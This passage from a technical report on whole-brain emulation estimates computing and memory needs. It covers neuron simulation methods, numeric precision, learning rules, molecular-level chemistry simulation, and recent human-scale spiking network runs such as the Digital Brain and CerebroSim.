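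Event-driven simulation can't be applied directly to some neuron models. To jump ahead, the program needs a formula for the neuron's state at any later time, and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations have no such formula. *Event- and Time-Driven Techniques Using Parallel CPU-GPU Co-processing for Spiking Neural Networks* gets around this by computing the neuron's behaviour in advance and storing it in tables. But a table with 100 values for each of four variables has 100 million entries, and each additional variable would multiply that by 100. Direct electrical contacts between neurons are also an obstacle, because they pass current all the time and so there is no event to wait for.

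Large simulators therefore usually combine the two methods. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2019) analyses three representative models in which the program updates neurons at fixed time steps and synapses when events occur.

The combination works well because the program can replace the variables of many synapses on a neuron with one running sum, if those synapses decay at the same rate and their effects add up. A spike then only adds its synapse's strength to the sum. *Mechanistic bridges* estimates that delivering a spike this way takes about 2 FLOP, well below the 10 allowed in the reference case. Brette and colleagues note that this shortcut fails for synapses that saturate and for NMDA receptors, a common type whose response depends nonlinearly on the neuron's voltage. A model that includes these in full detail may have to update individual synapses at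 every time step.

### Solvers and the largest safe time step

Between spikes, the integrate-and-fire equation is linear, so a program can solve it exactly. With a time constant of 20 ms, the distance from the resting voltage is multiplied by e^(−0.1/20), or about 0.995, in each 0.1 ms step. The program computes this factor once and reuses it. If the neuron also has a decaying input current, the program uses a small matrix of factors instead. Exact integration takes no more computation than forward Euler here. But if spikes change the membrane's conductance instead of injecting current, the factors keep changing, so the program can't compute them in advance.

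Even with an exact solution, a clock-driven simulation makes timing errors because it moves each spike to the next time step. Brette and colleagues compared clock-driven runs of a single neuron with an exact event-driven run. With strong input, the errors added up until spikes came late, disappeared or appeared when they shouldn't have. In a network of 225 neurons, whole episodes of synchronous firing shifted or disappeared. Average firing rates changed little.

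The Hodgkin-Huxley equations are harder to solve because they are stiff, which means some of their variables change much faster than others. Forward Euler becomes unstable when the step is longer than about twice the shortest time constant. If a quarter of the sodium channels are open at the height of a spike, the standard parameters give a time constant of about 0.03 ms for the voltage. A step of 0.1 ms is then unstable, even if the modeller needs little accuracy.

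Dividing a neuron into compartments makes this worse because short compartments exchange current quickly. Halving their length cuts the largest stable step to about a quarter. Simulators avoid this limit with an implicit method, which solves for the new voltages of all compartments together. For 1,000 compartments, standard elimination would take several hundred million operations per step. But a neuron branches like a tree, so the program can work inwards from the tips to the cell body and then back out, which takes about 8 operations per compartment. The channels in each compartment already take over a hundred operations, so solving for the voltages this way adds less than a tenth to the arithmetic.

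If the program holds the voltage fixed during a time step, each gate follows an exponential curve that the program can compute exactly. The simulator in *EDEN* uses this method for the gates and tree elimination for the voltages. Tian and Zhou (2020), in *Exponential Time Differencing Algorithm for Pulse-Coupled Hodgkin-Huxley Neural Networks*, developed a more elaborate version that adjusts its time step around spikes. Its steps were ten times longer than those of a standard second-order method, and it was more than ten times as efficient while still tracing the voltages accurately.

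A stable time step can still be too coarse to be useful. In the 2017 tests, a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron solved with an exponential method at 0.1 ms produced seven spikes instead of eight. Sandberg and Bostrom argue for a time resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 ms to capture spike timing, and for about 0.1 ms because ion channels open that fast. Tracking individual channels and enzymes would need steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter.

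The extra compute needed for a shorter time step depends on how the work divides between neurons and synapses. In the reference case, 1 ms steps would need 1.3 petaFLOP/s instead of 4.4, and 0.01 ms steps would need about 35. Synaptic events take the same amount of compute at all three step lengths.

### How many bits does each number need?

Scientific programs traditionally store non-integer numbers in 64 bits. Using 32 bits halves the storage for those numbers and the amount of data the program has to move, and many processors also do 32-bit arithmetic faster. *EDEN* uses 32 bits for everything except calculations that involve the simulated time. If a 32-bit clock counted in milliseconds, adding 0.1 would stop changing it after about 35 minutes of simulated time, because the result would round back to the old value.

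With 16 bits, the same problem can affect the neurons. Near −65 mV, the standard 16-bit format can only represent voltages 0.0625 mV apart. A neuron that is 5 mV from rest, with a time constant of 20 ms, should move by 0.025 mV in a 0.1 ms step. The computer rounds this change to zero, so the neuron never returns to rest. Storing the distance from the resting voltage instead of the voltage solves the problem at a 0.1 ms step, but at 0.01 ms the changes are again close to the rounding limit, so shorter steps tend to need more bits.

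Fixed-point formats, which store scaled whole numbers, need simpler circuits than floating-point formats. In *Stochastic rounding and reduced-precision fixed-point arithmetic for solving neural ordinary differential equations*, Hopkins, Mikaitis and colleagues (2020) tested them on Izhikevich neurons. They rounded numbers up or down at random, with odds that made the result correct on average. This gave smaller errors than ordinary rounding, and even than 32-bit floating-point numbers.

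The best-known test case for whole networks is a model of a patch of cortex with about 80,000 integrate-and-fire neurons and 0.3 billion synapses. According to *Constructive community race* (2025), independent researchers confirmed the model's results with different simulation codes. Van Albada and colleagues (2018) ran the model on SpiNNaker, a machine that uses fixed-point arithmetic, and found that its spike statistics were about as accurate as those from a conventional simulator.

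Such tests compare statistics because, in a chaotic network, even a difference in the last bit of one voltage soon changes the spike times. Adding the same inputs in a different order can produce that difference. An emulation can tolerate the changed spike times if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise and also behave like noise. A membrane that stops leaking, for example, introduces a bias that changes what the neuron computes.

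Storing synaptic strengths in fewer bits reduces only part of the memory a synapse needs, because much of that memory holds addresses and other bookkeeping. If a synapse takes 25 bytes, including 8 for its strength, storing the strength in 2 bytes saves 24% of the total.

### The extra work of learning

A common learning rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse if its spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires and weakens it if the spike arrives shortly after. The change shrinks exponentially with the time between the two spikes. Calculating the change directly takes about 16 operations. The program does this each time a spike arrives and each time the receiving neuron fires, so if both happen equally often, learning adds about 32 operations to each synaptic event.

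Simple versions of the rule can be computed without most of that work. Each neuron can keep a decaying record of its own recent spikes, which all its synapses share. An update then needs only a multiplication, an addition and a check that the strength is within its limits. Learning adds about 6 operations per event to the 2 for delivery, for a total of about 8, which is within the reference allowance of 10. Richer rules need much more computation. Some models of synaptic learning track over 30 substances, and if each needed 10 operations every 0.1 ms, a single synapse would take 3 million FLOP/s.

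Learning also makes timing errors matter more. Suppose three spikes reach a neuron within one time step and the second makes it fire. With exact times, the learning rule strengthens the first two synapses and weakens the third. A clock-driven program that moves all three spikes to the end of the step strengthens all three synapses. Brette and colleagues found that identical models could strengthen or weaken the same synapse depending on the precision of the simulation. Matching firing rates over a few seconds is therefore weak evidence that an emulation would form the same memories as the original.

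### Replacing a detailed neuron with a trained network

Another way to reduce the arithmetic is to train an artificial neural network to predict a detailed neuron model's spikes from its inputs, then run the network instead. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) did this for a large neuron from rat cortex in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*. The network needed five to eight layers to match the neuron model at millisecond resolution, but one hidden layer was enough once they removed the NMDA receptors from the neuron model.

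The best network scored about 0.99 at distinguishing milliseconds with a spike from milliseconds without one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But spikes are rare, so a network with a good score can still make many mistakes. For a neuron that fires once per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would add about ten false spikes every second.

Networks of this kind have millions of parameters, and each parameter takes roughly two operations per simulated millisecond. A thousand Hodgkin-Huxley compartments at 0.1 ms steps take 1.2 million operations per millisecond, so the network saves no arithmetic, although it may suit a graphics processor better. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler et al., 2023) matched the same neuron with fewer than 10,000 parameters, or about 20,000 operations per millisecond. That is about 60 times fewer than the thousand compartments need, but still 400 times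 more than an integrate-and-fire neuron needs.

It is unclear how much of this saving would carry over to a whole brain. Neurons differ in shape and ion channels, so an emulation might need separately trained parameters for each cell, or a reliable way to derive them from a scan. At 4 bytes per parameter, 10,000 parameters for each of 86 billion neurons would take 3.4 petabytes, more than the reference case needs for its synapses. The trained network also reproduces only the neuron's output. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, the result could count as an emulation at the level of whole neurons, but only as a simulation of what happens inside each one. It could not be relied on to respond correctly to a drug or chemical change missing from its training data.

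## What would an emulation at the level of molecules need?

An emulation that must respond correctly to any drug or chemical change has to simulate the chemistry inside its cells. A program can represent a chemical as a continuous concentration, as individual molecules that react at random, or as atoms that exert forces on one another. Levels 6 to 10 of the roadmap go from concentrations to single molecules, and the roadmap's compute estimates rise from 10²⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s. Much of that rise depends on the choice of method and time step.

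### Concentrations in small volumes

A reaction-diffusion model divides the inside of a cell into small volumes, or voxels, and stores the concentration of each chemical in each voxel. At every time step, the program calculates how much of each chemical the reactions produce or use up, and how much flows into neighbouring voxels. The number of values to update is therefore the number of voxels multiplied by the number of chemicals.

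Halving the width of the voxels makes eight times as many of them. With a simple solver, it also cuts the largest stable time step to a quarter, so the total work rises 32-fold. That time step is about h²/6D, where h is the voxel width and D is the diffusion constant, which measures how fast the chemical spreads. Free calcium ions have a diffusion constant of about 200 µm² per second, so voxels 40 nanometres wide need time steps no longer than 1.3 microseconds. An implicit solver avoids this limit.

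Keto, Seppälä and colleagues (2026) used 40-nanometre voxels to simulate calcium in the finest branches of astrocytes, a type of glial cell (*Modeling reaction–diffusion processes in simplified to complex astroglial branchlet geometries*). For another simulation program, they divided the same branches into tetrahedra of about 0.0000095 µm³ each. One human branch of 3.8 µm³ needed 406,199 tetrahedra.

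At levels 6 to 9, the roadmap divides a 1.4-litre brain into 10¹⁶ compartments of 0.14 µm³ each, about the size of a dendritic spine. Filling the same volume with tetrahedra as small as those of Keto and colleagues would take 1.5 × 10²⁰ of them, roughly 15,000 times as many. A spine may not always need such a fine grid, since free calcium crosses half a micrometre in about 0.2 ms and soon evens out. Shape matters more in thin, irregular branches. Keto and colleagues found that human astrocytes and Bergmann glia, a cell type in the mouse cerebellum, had distinct calcium signals because their branches are built differently.

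### Counting molecules

Concentrations become misleading when there are very few molecules, because a concentration model leaves out random variation in their number. At a typical resting concentration of 0.1 micromolar, a spine of 0.1 µm³ contains about six free calcium ions, and random variation in that number is around 40% of the average.

Leaving out chance fluctuations could affect memory. A chemical network with two stable states can act as a switch and store one bit. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work by Upinder Bhalla in which such networks lose their stability in volumes below about a femtolitre (1 µm³), where chance fluctuations can flip the switch. A concentration model of the same network would hold its state indefinitely, so a synapse in a level 6 or level 7 emulation could store information more reliably than a real one.

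The Gillespie algorithm handles small numbers of molecules by simulating reactions one at a time. It computes the rate of every possible reaction from the current molecule counts, then draws a random waiting time until the next reaction. It picks each reaction with probability proportional to its rate, updates the counts and repeats. STEPS, a simulator for neurons, extends this to space by dividing the cell into tetrahedra and treating a molecule's move into a neighbouring tetrahedron as another reaction.

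The computing time then depends on the number of events, most of which can be moves between subvolumes. If subvolumes are 20 nanometres wide, a protein with a diffusion constant of 10 µm² per second moves about 150,000 times per second. Halving the width quadruples that number. Parallel versions of STEPS save work by handling diffusion separately from the reactions, but diffusion still took 65 to 95% of the computing time in one test of a whole dendrite (Chen, Carel and colleagues, 2022, *STEPS 4.0*).

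MCell, another simulator, gives each molecule its own position. At every time step it moves each molecule a short random distance and checks whether any two have come close enough to react. The computation grows with the number of molecules multiplied by the number of steps. MCell does not track water molecules, because the random movement represents the effect of collisions with them.

This makes a large difference to the roadmap's level 10, which assumes 10²⁵ molecules and 10¹⁵ steps per second. Nearly all of those molecules are water, and only atomic simulations need steps as short as one femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). If protein makes up a tenth of the brain's mass and an average protein weighs 50,000 times as much as a hydrogen atom, the brain contains about 2 × 10²¹ protein molecules. Tracking only these, with microsecond steps and the roadmap's 1,000 FLOP per update, would take 2 × 10³⁰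 FLOP/s, close to the level 9 total. The water and the femtosecond step therefore account for nearly all of the jump between levels 9 and 10.

### Moving every atom

Molecular dynamics computes the forces between atoms and moves each atom accordingly. Each step covers only a femtosecond or two because the bonds between atoms vibrate fast. If the program ignores short-range forces beyond a fixed distance and uses an efficient method for the long-range ones, the work per step grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. Watery material has about 100 atoms per cubic nanometre, so a dendritic spine of 0.1 µm³ has around 10 billion.

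The number of steps is a harder obstacle to overcome than the number of atoms. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a program can't compute them in parallel. A machine that completed a million steps per second would take about 32 years to simulate one second in femtosecond steps. Adding processors can reduce the time it takes to compute each step, but only until communication between them takes up most of that time.

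Modellers can reduce both numbers by merging several atoms into one particle, which also permits longer steps. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes such a model of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers stripped to 452 protein-coding genes. The model contains 7,193 proteins, 554 RNA structures and 34,693 small molecules. It is 200 nanometres across, half the diameter of the real cell, and so has an eighth of its volume.

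In brain emulation, molecular dynamics can probably only be used realistically to study single proteins. It could supply the reaction rates and binding strengths that the coarser methods need.

### What detailed runs have taken

Some of the most detailed chemical simulations of neurons model the Purkinje cell of the cerebellum. In *STEPS 3*, Chen, Hepburn and colleagues (2017) describe an earlier project that simulated a burst of calcium activity in about a quarter of the cell's dendritic tree. It took months on a desktop computer. Chen, Carel and colleagues report that a single run, covering half a second of activity in a sub-branch, often took weeks. A two-week run would be 2.4 million times slower than real time. They also report that parallel versions improved performance by a factor in the thousands, but a thousandfold gain would still leave such a run 2,400 times slower than real time.

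Their 2022 test covered the whole dendritic tree, with 853,193 tetrahedra, 15 kinds of molecule and 22 reactions, but no electrical activity. They ran it on 32 to 16,384 processor cores, and the speed rose at least in proportion to the number of cores up to 4,096. The older parallel version stored the complete mesh on every core, which took more than 2 gigabytes per core. The new one divides the mesh among the cores, and on 32 cores it needed 630 megabytes per core, or about 20 gigabytes in total.

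If each of 86 billion neurons needed 20 gigabytes, the brain would need 1.7 × 10²¹ bytes, more than the roadmap estimates for level 9. This overstates the total because Purkinje cells are much larger than most neurons. On the other hand, 15 kinds of molecule is far fewer than the 1,000 proteins and metabolites per compartment that the roadmap assumes.

Keto and colleagues note that the simulator MCell can't spread one run over many processors, although it can run several independent simulations at once. That is enough for gathering statistics about a synapse, but a brain emulation would be a single connected run. The limitation comes more from MCell itself than from the approach of simulating single molecules. Chen, Carel and colleagues report that pSpatiocyte, a parallel simulator that moves single molecules on a lattice, ran 7,686 times faster with 663,552 cores than with 64. Perfect scaling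 would have made it 10,368 times faster.

The most complete simulations of a cell's chemistry are of the bacterium JCVI-syn3A. An earlier model covered 20 minutes of its life, according to an article by NVIDIA, which makes the processors involved. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (2026), Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues extended the simulation to the full cell cycle, including metabolism, growth, the copying of the chromosome and division. They combined several methods because no single one suits all these processes.

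Fifty simulations of a living cell used 15,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time on the supercomputer Delta, according to *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Center for Quantitative Cell Biology, 2026). Each simulation covered a cell cycle of 105 minutes and took four to six days on two GPUs, so a six-day run was 82 times slower than the real cell. Simulating the copying of the chromosome nearly doubled the running time until the team moved it to a separate GPU (*Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, University of Illinois, 2026). The model still omits some molecular interactions.

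Zane Thornburg told NVIDIA that the earlier calculations would take years if done serially or atom by atom. The atomic version would take about 38,000 years at a million steps per second, because twenty minutes contain 1.2 × 10¹⁸ femtoseconds and each step covers one femtosecond.

### From one bacterium to a brain

The bacterial runs used 300 GPU-hours per cell cycle, or about 170 GPU-seconds for each simulated second. A rough way to scale this up is to assume that a given volume of brain takes as much computation to simulate as the same volume of bacterium.

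| Step | Calculation | GPUs needed for real time |
|---|---|---|
| One bacterium | 300 GPU-hours ÷ 105 minutes | 170 |
| One neuron with its share of other tissue | 16,300 µm³ ÷ 0.034 µm³ = 490,000 bacterial volumes | 8 × 10⁷ |
| A human brain | 86 billion neurons | 7 × 10¹⁸ |

The volume per neuron is the roadmap's 1.4-litre brain volume divided by 86 billion neurons, so it includes glia, blood vessels and the fluid between cells. The bacterium's volume is that of a sphere 400 nanometres across. At a nominal 10¹³ FLOP/s per GPU, the total peak capacity is 7 × 10³¹ FLOP/s, which is 70 times the level 9 figure and far below the level 10 figure.

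Several of the assumptions could be off by a large factor. Mature neurons don't copy their chromosomes, so one of the two GPUs might be unnecessary, which would halve the total. But a neuron has far more kinds of protein than a bacterium with about 500 genes, and it has electrical activity that the bacterial model leaves out. The calculation also assumes that 7 × 10¹⁸ GPUs could share the work without waiting for one another. An emulation that ran a thousand times slower than a real brain would still need 7 × 10¹⁵ GPUs.

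The serial Purkinje run suggests a smaller requirement. If the sub-branch was a quarter of the tree, simulating one whole tree in real time would take about 10 million processor cores. A core does much less work than a GPU, but the model contained only a small part of the cell's chemistry. By either estimate, a complete molecular simulation of a brain is far beyond existing machines.

### The case for summarising the chemistry

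Much of this computation may be avoidable, because a cell's processes run at very different speeds. Gene expression, for example, changes over minutes to hours, as Sandberg and Bostrom note. Their level 7 estimate assumes that all 10¹⁹ concentrations are updated 10,000 times per second. If only 1% of the concentrations needed updating that often and the rest only once per second, the compute would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP/s, nearly all of it for the fast-changing chemicals.

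Gene expression alone would take little computation or storage. Most neurons have one nucleus, so a program could store one expression level for each of about 20,000 genes in each of 86 billion neurons. Updating these levels once a minute at 10 FLOP each would take 0.3 petaFLOP/s, less than a tenth of the reference case. Storing them at 4 bytes each would take 6.9 petabytes. This estimate leaves out interactions between genes, which could multiply the arithmetic, but it suggests that an emulation could include slow chemistry without simulating molecules everywhere.

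There are too many synapses for that approach to be enough, so a program would also have to summarise what their chemistry does. Sandberg and Bostrom list its core functions as starting a change, responding selectively to patterns of input, expressing the change and maintaining it. Storing ten variables per synapse for these functions would take 4 petabytes for 10¹⁴ synapses, at 4 bytes per variable. At 10 FLOP per update, updating each variable when a spike arrives, once per second, would take 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and updating it every millisecond would take 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Both figures are many orders of magnitude below the compute needed at level 7.

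Modellers can also include some effects of a cell's crowded interior in the reaction equations. Ordinary equations assume that molecules diffuse freely and collide at random, but proteins anchored to a surface do neither. Sandberg and Bostrom mention "fractal kinetics", an adjustment that partly corrects for this without tracking any molecule's position.

### What a summary could lose

A summary works only if it keeps whatever affects the synapse later. CaMKII, an enzyme that helps strengthen synapses, is a difficult case. Calcium activates it through a smaller protein, calmodulin, and its subunits can then attach phosphate groups to one another. *A spatial model of autophosphorylation of CaMKII* predicts that trapping calmodulin on the enzyme greatly prolongs the phosphorylated state after a synapse begins to change. If so, the enzyme's present activity alone would be a poor predictor of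 how long the effect will last.

CaMKII typically has twelve subunits. If each could be in ten states, there would be up to 10¹² combinations, too many to list as separate chemicals. The CaMKII model avoids listing them by using MCell4, the version of MCell that Husar, Ordyan and colleagues (2024) present in *MCell4 with BioNetGen*. MCell4 stores rules for what a subunit can do in a given state and applies them as molecules meet, so the simulation only has to record the states of each enzyme's own subunits. The roadmap's level 8 allows only ten states per protein, which would be too few for this enzyme. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that a program might have to store data for individual protein molecules.

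This is good evidence that modellers need molecular detail to discover how long the enzyme stays active, but weaker evidence that an emulation must simulate the enzyme in every synapse. If trapping mainly slows the decay of the enzyme's activity, a synapse model could represent it with one slow variable whose decay rate depends on recent calcium. That shortcut would fail if two synapses with the same values for all the summary variables later behaved differently because their molecules were arranged differently.

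Random behaviour of molecules can also affect spikes. Chen, Carel and colleagues simulated a cable one millimetre long with individually random sodium and potassium channels. A significant number of spikes failed when each channel had a conductance of 20 picosiemens, a biologically plausible value, but the failures almost disappeared when the membrane had more channels of only 4 picosiemens each. A model with a smooth average conductance would not reproduce these failures. Adding a random term to each current would take far less computation than simulating every channel, but the term would have to produce the right pattern of failures.

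The gold-standard comparison that Sandberg and Bostrom proposed would test a synapse model directly if it covered hours of irregular activity and included drugs or other conditions that the modellers had not used to fit the model. Such long tests are impractical for large structures. At 2,400 times slower than real time, simulating one hour of activity in the Purkinje sub-branch would take 100 days. A single spine is far smaller and so a more practical place to start, but simulating it alone could not test the gene expression and protein supply that a synapse shares with the rest of its neuron.

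## What have human-scale simulations cost so far?

At least two research groups have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs) with a model called the Digital Brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with the same number of neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Both groups used integrate-and-fire point neurons, which puts their models at level 4 of the roadmap.

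The table compares these runs with four older ones, marked as historical. Most of the older figures come from a survey in *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) and should be read with some caution. For example, the survey gives IBM's 2009 cat-scale model 0.887 trillion synapses in its text and 8.87 trillion in its table.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Installed memory (petabytes) | Real-time factor |
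|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, 2012 (historical) | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Integrate-and-fire, 1 ms steps | IBM Blue Gene/Q | Not listed | 388 |
| NEST, 2013–2014 (historical) | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Integrate-and-fire, 0.1 ms steps | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 1.3 | 2,482 |
| Cortical sheet, 2019 (historical) | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | Integrate-and-fire, 0.1 ms steps | K computer, 63,504 nodes | 1.0 | 322 |
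| Cerebellum, 2020 (historical) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Not listed, 0.1 ms steps | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 1.3 | 416 |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Integrate-and-fire, 1 ms steps | 14,012 GPUs | 0.22 (GPUs only) | 65 to 119 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 10.6 | Not stated |

### The historical runs

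The number of neurons is a poor guide to the size of these runs. Compass simulated 65 billion neurons, three quarters as many as in a human brain, but only about 250 synapses per neuron. IBM wrote the program to develop TrueNorth, a low-power chip with neurons built into its circuits, and the neurons in the run were divided among 256 million simulated TrueNorth cores. The cerebellum model had even fewer synapses per neuron, about 80.

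The NEST run had far fewer neurons but about 6,000 synapses per neuron. In *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*, Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) adapted NEST, a widely used simulator, to fill all the available memory of Japan's K computer. They wired their test network at random. Simulating one second of activity took 41 minutes on 82,944 nodes, or about 57,000 node-hours.

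The cortical sheet had twice as many synapses and ran on the same computer, but one simulated second took only about 5,700 node-hours. Its neurons connected according to distance, and the program divided the sheet into tiles, so many spikes probably traveled only a short way. The two networks differed in other ways too, so better software may account for only part of the tenfold reduction in node-hours.

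### The Digital Brain

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) describes the Fudan group's model, which is based on MRI scans of Jianfeng Feng, a co-author. The model has 16.3 billion neurons in the cortex, 69 billion in the cerebellum and the rest in deeper structures. A neuron in the cortex receives 1,000 inputs on average, and one in the cerebellum receives 100. The model leaves out the time that real spikes take to arrive.

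The Digital Brain's total of 47.8 trillion synapses appears to count every connection twice. Each connection has two weights, one for each of two receptor types. Multiplying the number of neurons in each region by the number of inputs per neuron gives about 23.9 trillion connections, half the published figure. The group also reports 49.52 trillion parameters, which equals 47.8 trillion weights plus 20 parameters for each of the 86 billion neurons. If one connection counts as one synapse, the Digital Brain had about a quarter as many synapses as CerebroSim.

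One simulated second took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired 7 times per second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes per second and 118.8 seconds at 30. The group measured these times over the last 0.8 seconds of four-second simulations and left out the time for input and output. At the lowest firing rate, one simulated second took about 250 GPU-hours.

Raising the firing rate fourfold less than doubled the computing time, so most of the computing time at 7 spikes per second did not depend on spikes. If the trend continues down to 1 spike per second, the rate in the reference case, the real-time factor would still be nearly 50. There are only three measurements to extrapolate from, but they suggest that a brain with a lower firing rate would not take much less computing time to simulate with this program.

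Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a human neuron can have as many as 10,000 synapses, and they attribute their lower number to limits on communication and memory access. In their tests, ten times as many synapses per neuron required about nine times as much hardware. At that rate, the same increase across the whole model would require around 126,000 of the same GPUs.

### CerebroSim

Feng and colleagues used 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. Each node has 608 processor cores, 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower memory. As in the Digital Brain, MRI scans determined how many neurons to place in each small region and how strongly to connect the regions. Each synapse has a fixed strength and its own delay. With about 1,160 synapses per neuron, the network is about the same size as the reference case.

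The program scaled well to more nodes. When the team increased the size of the network along with the number of nodes, from 144 to 18,432, the computing time stayed between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds. Efficiency at the largest size was 91%, or 77% with start-up and shutdown included. In another test, the same whole-brain network ran about 3.8 times faster on 18,432 nodes than on 4,608, close to the ideal of four.

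The paper's text and captions don't state how much brain time the 2,900 seconds of computing covered, so readers can't calculate a real-time factor from them. The factor would be about 2,900 if the program simulated one second and 29 if it simulated 100 seconds. Readers can calculate only that the main phase of the full run took about 15,000 node-hours.

The sustained speed can't replace the missing figure, because extra arithmetic can raise it without making the simulation any faster. CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, more than five times what the reference case needs to run in real time. But the reference case counts only neuron updates and synaptic events, with a few operations for each. A working program may do far more arithmetic per simulated second, for example to generate the random background spikes that CerebroSim feeds to its neurons. So CerebroSim did not necessarily run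 five times faster than a real brain.

### Sustained speed and peak speed

Each LineShine node has a peak speed of about 120.6 teraFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, so 18,432 of them have a peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. CerebroSim sustained 1.1% of that.

The Digital Brain also used little of its hardware's peak speed. Lu and colleagues measured the speed of each stage of the program on GPUs with a peak of about 9 teraFLOP/s. Computing synaptic currents reached 1.7% of that peak, updating voltages reached 0.6%, and adding up incoming spikes, which involves a lot of waiting for data, reached about 0.03%.

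Comparing an estimated compute requirement with a machine's peak speed can therefore be very misleading. The 18,432 LineShine nodes that CerebroSim used have a combined peak of more than twice the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s that the roadmap gives for level 4, but CerebroSim sustained only 2.4% of the roadmap figure. At CerebroSim's utilisation, the reference case would need a machine with a peak of about 400 petaFLOP/s to sustain its 4.4 petaFLOP/s. That is about 18% of the nodes' combined peak, rather than the 0.2% obtained by comparing 4.4 petaFLOP/s with the peak directly.

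The 1% figure may not apply to more detailed models. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that communicating spikes between nodes is the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons, while neurons with many compartments require solving many more equations. A level 5 model might therefore use a larger share of the peak speed, although it would need far more arithmetic.

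### Measured bytes per synapse

Dividing a machine's installed memory by the number of connections gives an upper limit on the memory used per connection. The true figure is lower, because neurons, communication buffers and the operating system also use memory, and some may have been unused.

| Run | Installed memory (terabytes) | Connections | Bytes per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM cat-scale model, 2009 (historical) | 144 | 8.87 trillion | 16 |
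| NEST on K (historical) | 1,330 | 11.1 trillion | 120 |
| Cortical sheet on K (historical) | 1,020 | 24.5 trillion | 41 |
| Digital Brain | 224 | 23.9 trillion | 9 |
| NEST GPU | 66 | 2.59 trillion | 25 |
| CerebroSim on 4,608 nodes | 2,650 | 100 trillion | 27 |

The NEST figure for K is high partly because of bookkeeping. A neuron's 6,000 targets were scattered over hundreds of thousands of program threads, so a thread that held any of them usually held just one. Earlier versions of NEST stored a separate list on each thread for every neuron with targets there, so nearly every synapse carried the overhead of a whole list. Kunkel and colleagues designed a simpler structure for lists with a single entry. They also shortened or removed several stored references, which saved about 22 bytes per synapse. For 11.1 trillion synapses, that comes to 244 terabytes, almost a fifth of the memory installed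 on the nodes.

The Digital Brain's figure is surprisingly low. Lu and colleagues describe a table that stores two neuron numbers, a GPU number and two weights for each connection, which adds up to 18 bytes. At that size, 23.9 trillion connections would need 430 terabytes, nearly twice the GPUs' combined memory, so the full run must have used a more compact format or kept some of the data elsewhere. Golosio and colleagues say the Digital Brain simulator does not store information about individual synapses.

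Golosio and colleagues store every synapse in NEST GPU, a version of NEST for graphics processors. In their tests on the Leonardo supercomputer, each GPU had 64 gigabytes of memory and held 225,000 neurons with 2.53 billion synapses. Their largest run used 1,024 GPUs and simulated 230 million neurons, less than 0.3% of the number in a human brain.

To test whether larger networks would fit in memory, they used four GPUs to build only those GPUs' shares of a much larger network, without simulating any activity. They estimate that JUPITER, an exascale supercomputer in Germany, could hold about 2 × 10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex. The estimate covers only memory, so it doesn't include a real-time factor. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses would fill about 39,500 GPUs like Leonardo's, which together have 2.5 petabytes of memory.

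CerebroSim's whole-brain network needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have 27 bytes of installed memory per synapse. The network may have used much less, because the node counts tested mostly rose by factors of two or four, and 4,608 may have been the first that was large enough. A network a quarter the size of the brain ran on 576 nodes, which have only 13 bytes per synapse if that network had a quarter of the synapses.

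The team also tested ways to save memory on 144 nodes and 0.78% of the brain's regions. A more compact index reduced memory use to 65% of the original. Regenerating synapses from a stored seed when needed, instead of storing them, reduced it to 21.8%. It is unclear whether the full run stored or regenerated its synapses.

These results support the reference case's 25 bytes per synapse as a reasonable allowance for fixed synapses that a program stores one by one. They are weaker evidence about how much memory an emulation would need. A program can regenerate wiring from a seed only if a random rule produced it, so an emulation would have to store a particular person's connections, along with any changes in strength from learning.

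### Wiring, learning and behaviour

The Digital Brain and CerebroSim are based on scans of living people, but the scans did not show individual connections. In the Digital Brain, the smallest unit of the scan is a cube 3 millimetres wide. Each cube contains about 830,000 model neurons if it is in the cortex and 43 million if it is in the cerebellum. The scan gives an estimate of how strongly pairs of cubes connect, but not in which direction. Within those limits, the program chooses individual connections at random. For the circuits inside each cube of cortex, its developers used anatomical data from the visual cortex of cats.

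Only about four million ordered pairs of cubes have a connection in the scan data. The program turns these into almost 24 trillion connections, or about six million for each measured value. Running it again with a different random seed would produce different wiring with the same overall statistics. If a person's memories depend on which neurons connect and how strongly, this method can't reproduce them.

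Neither model can learn. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they considered the biological evidence insufficient to set its parameters across the whole brain. Lu and colleagues list changing synaptic weights among the features their model lacks. The older NEST benchmark network did include learning. All its connections between excitatory neurons, 64% of the total, changed strength according to a spike-timing rule, but the wiring was random, so the network contained none of a real brain's memories.

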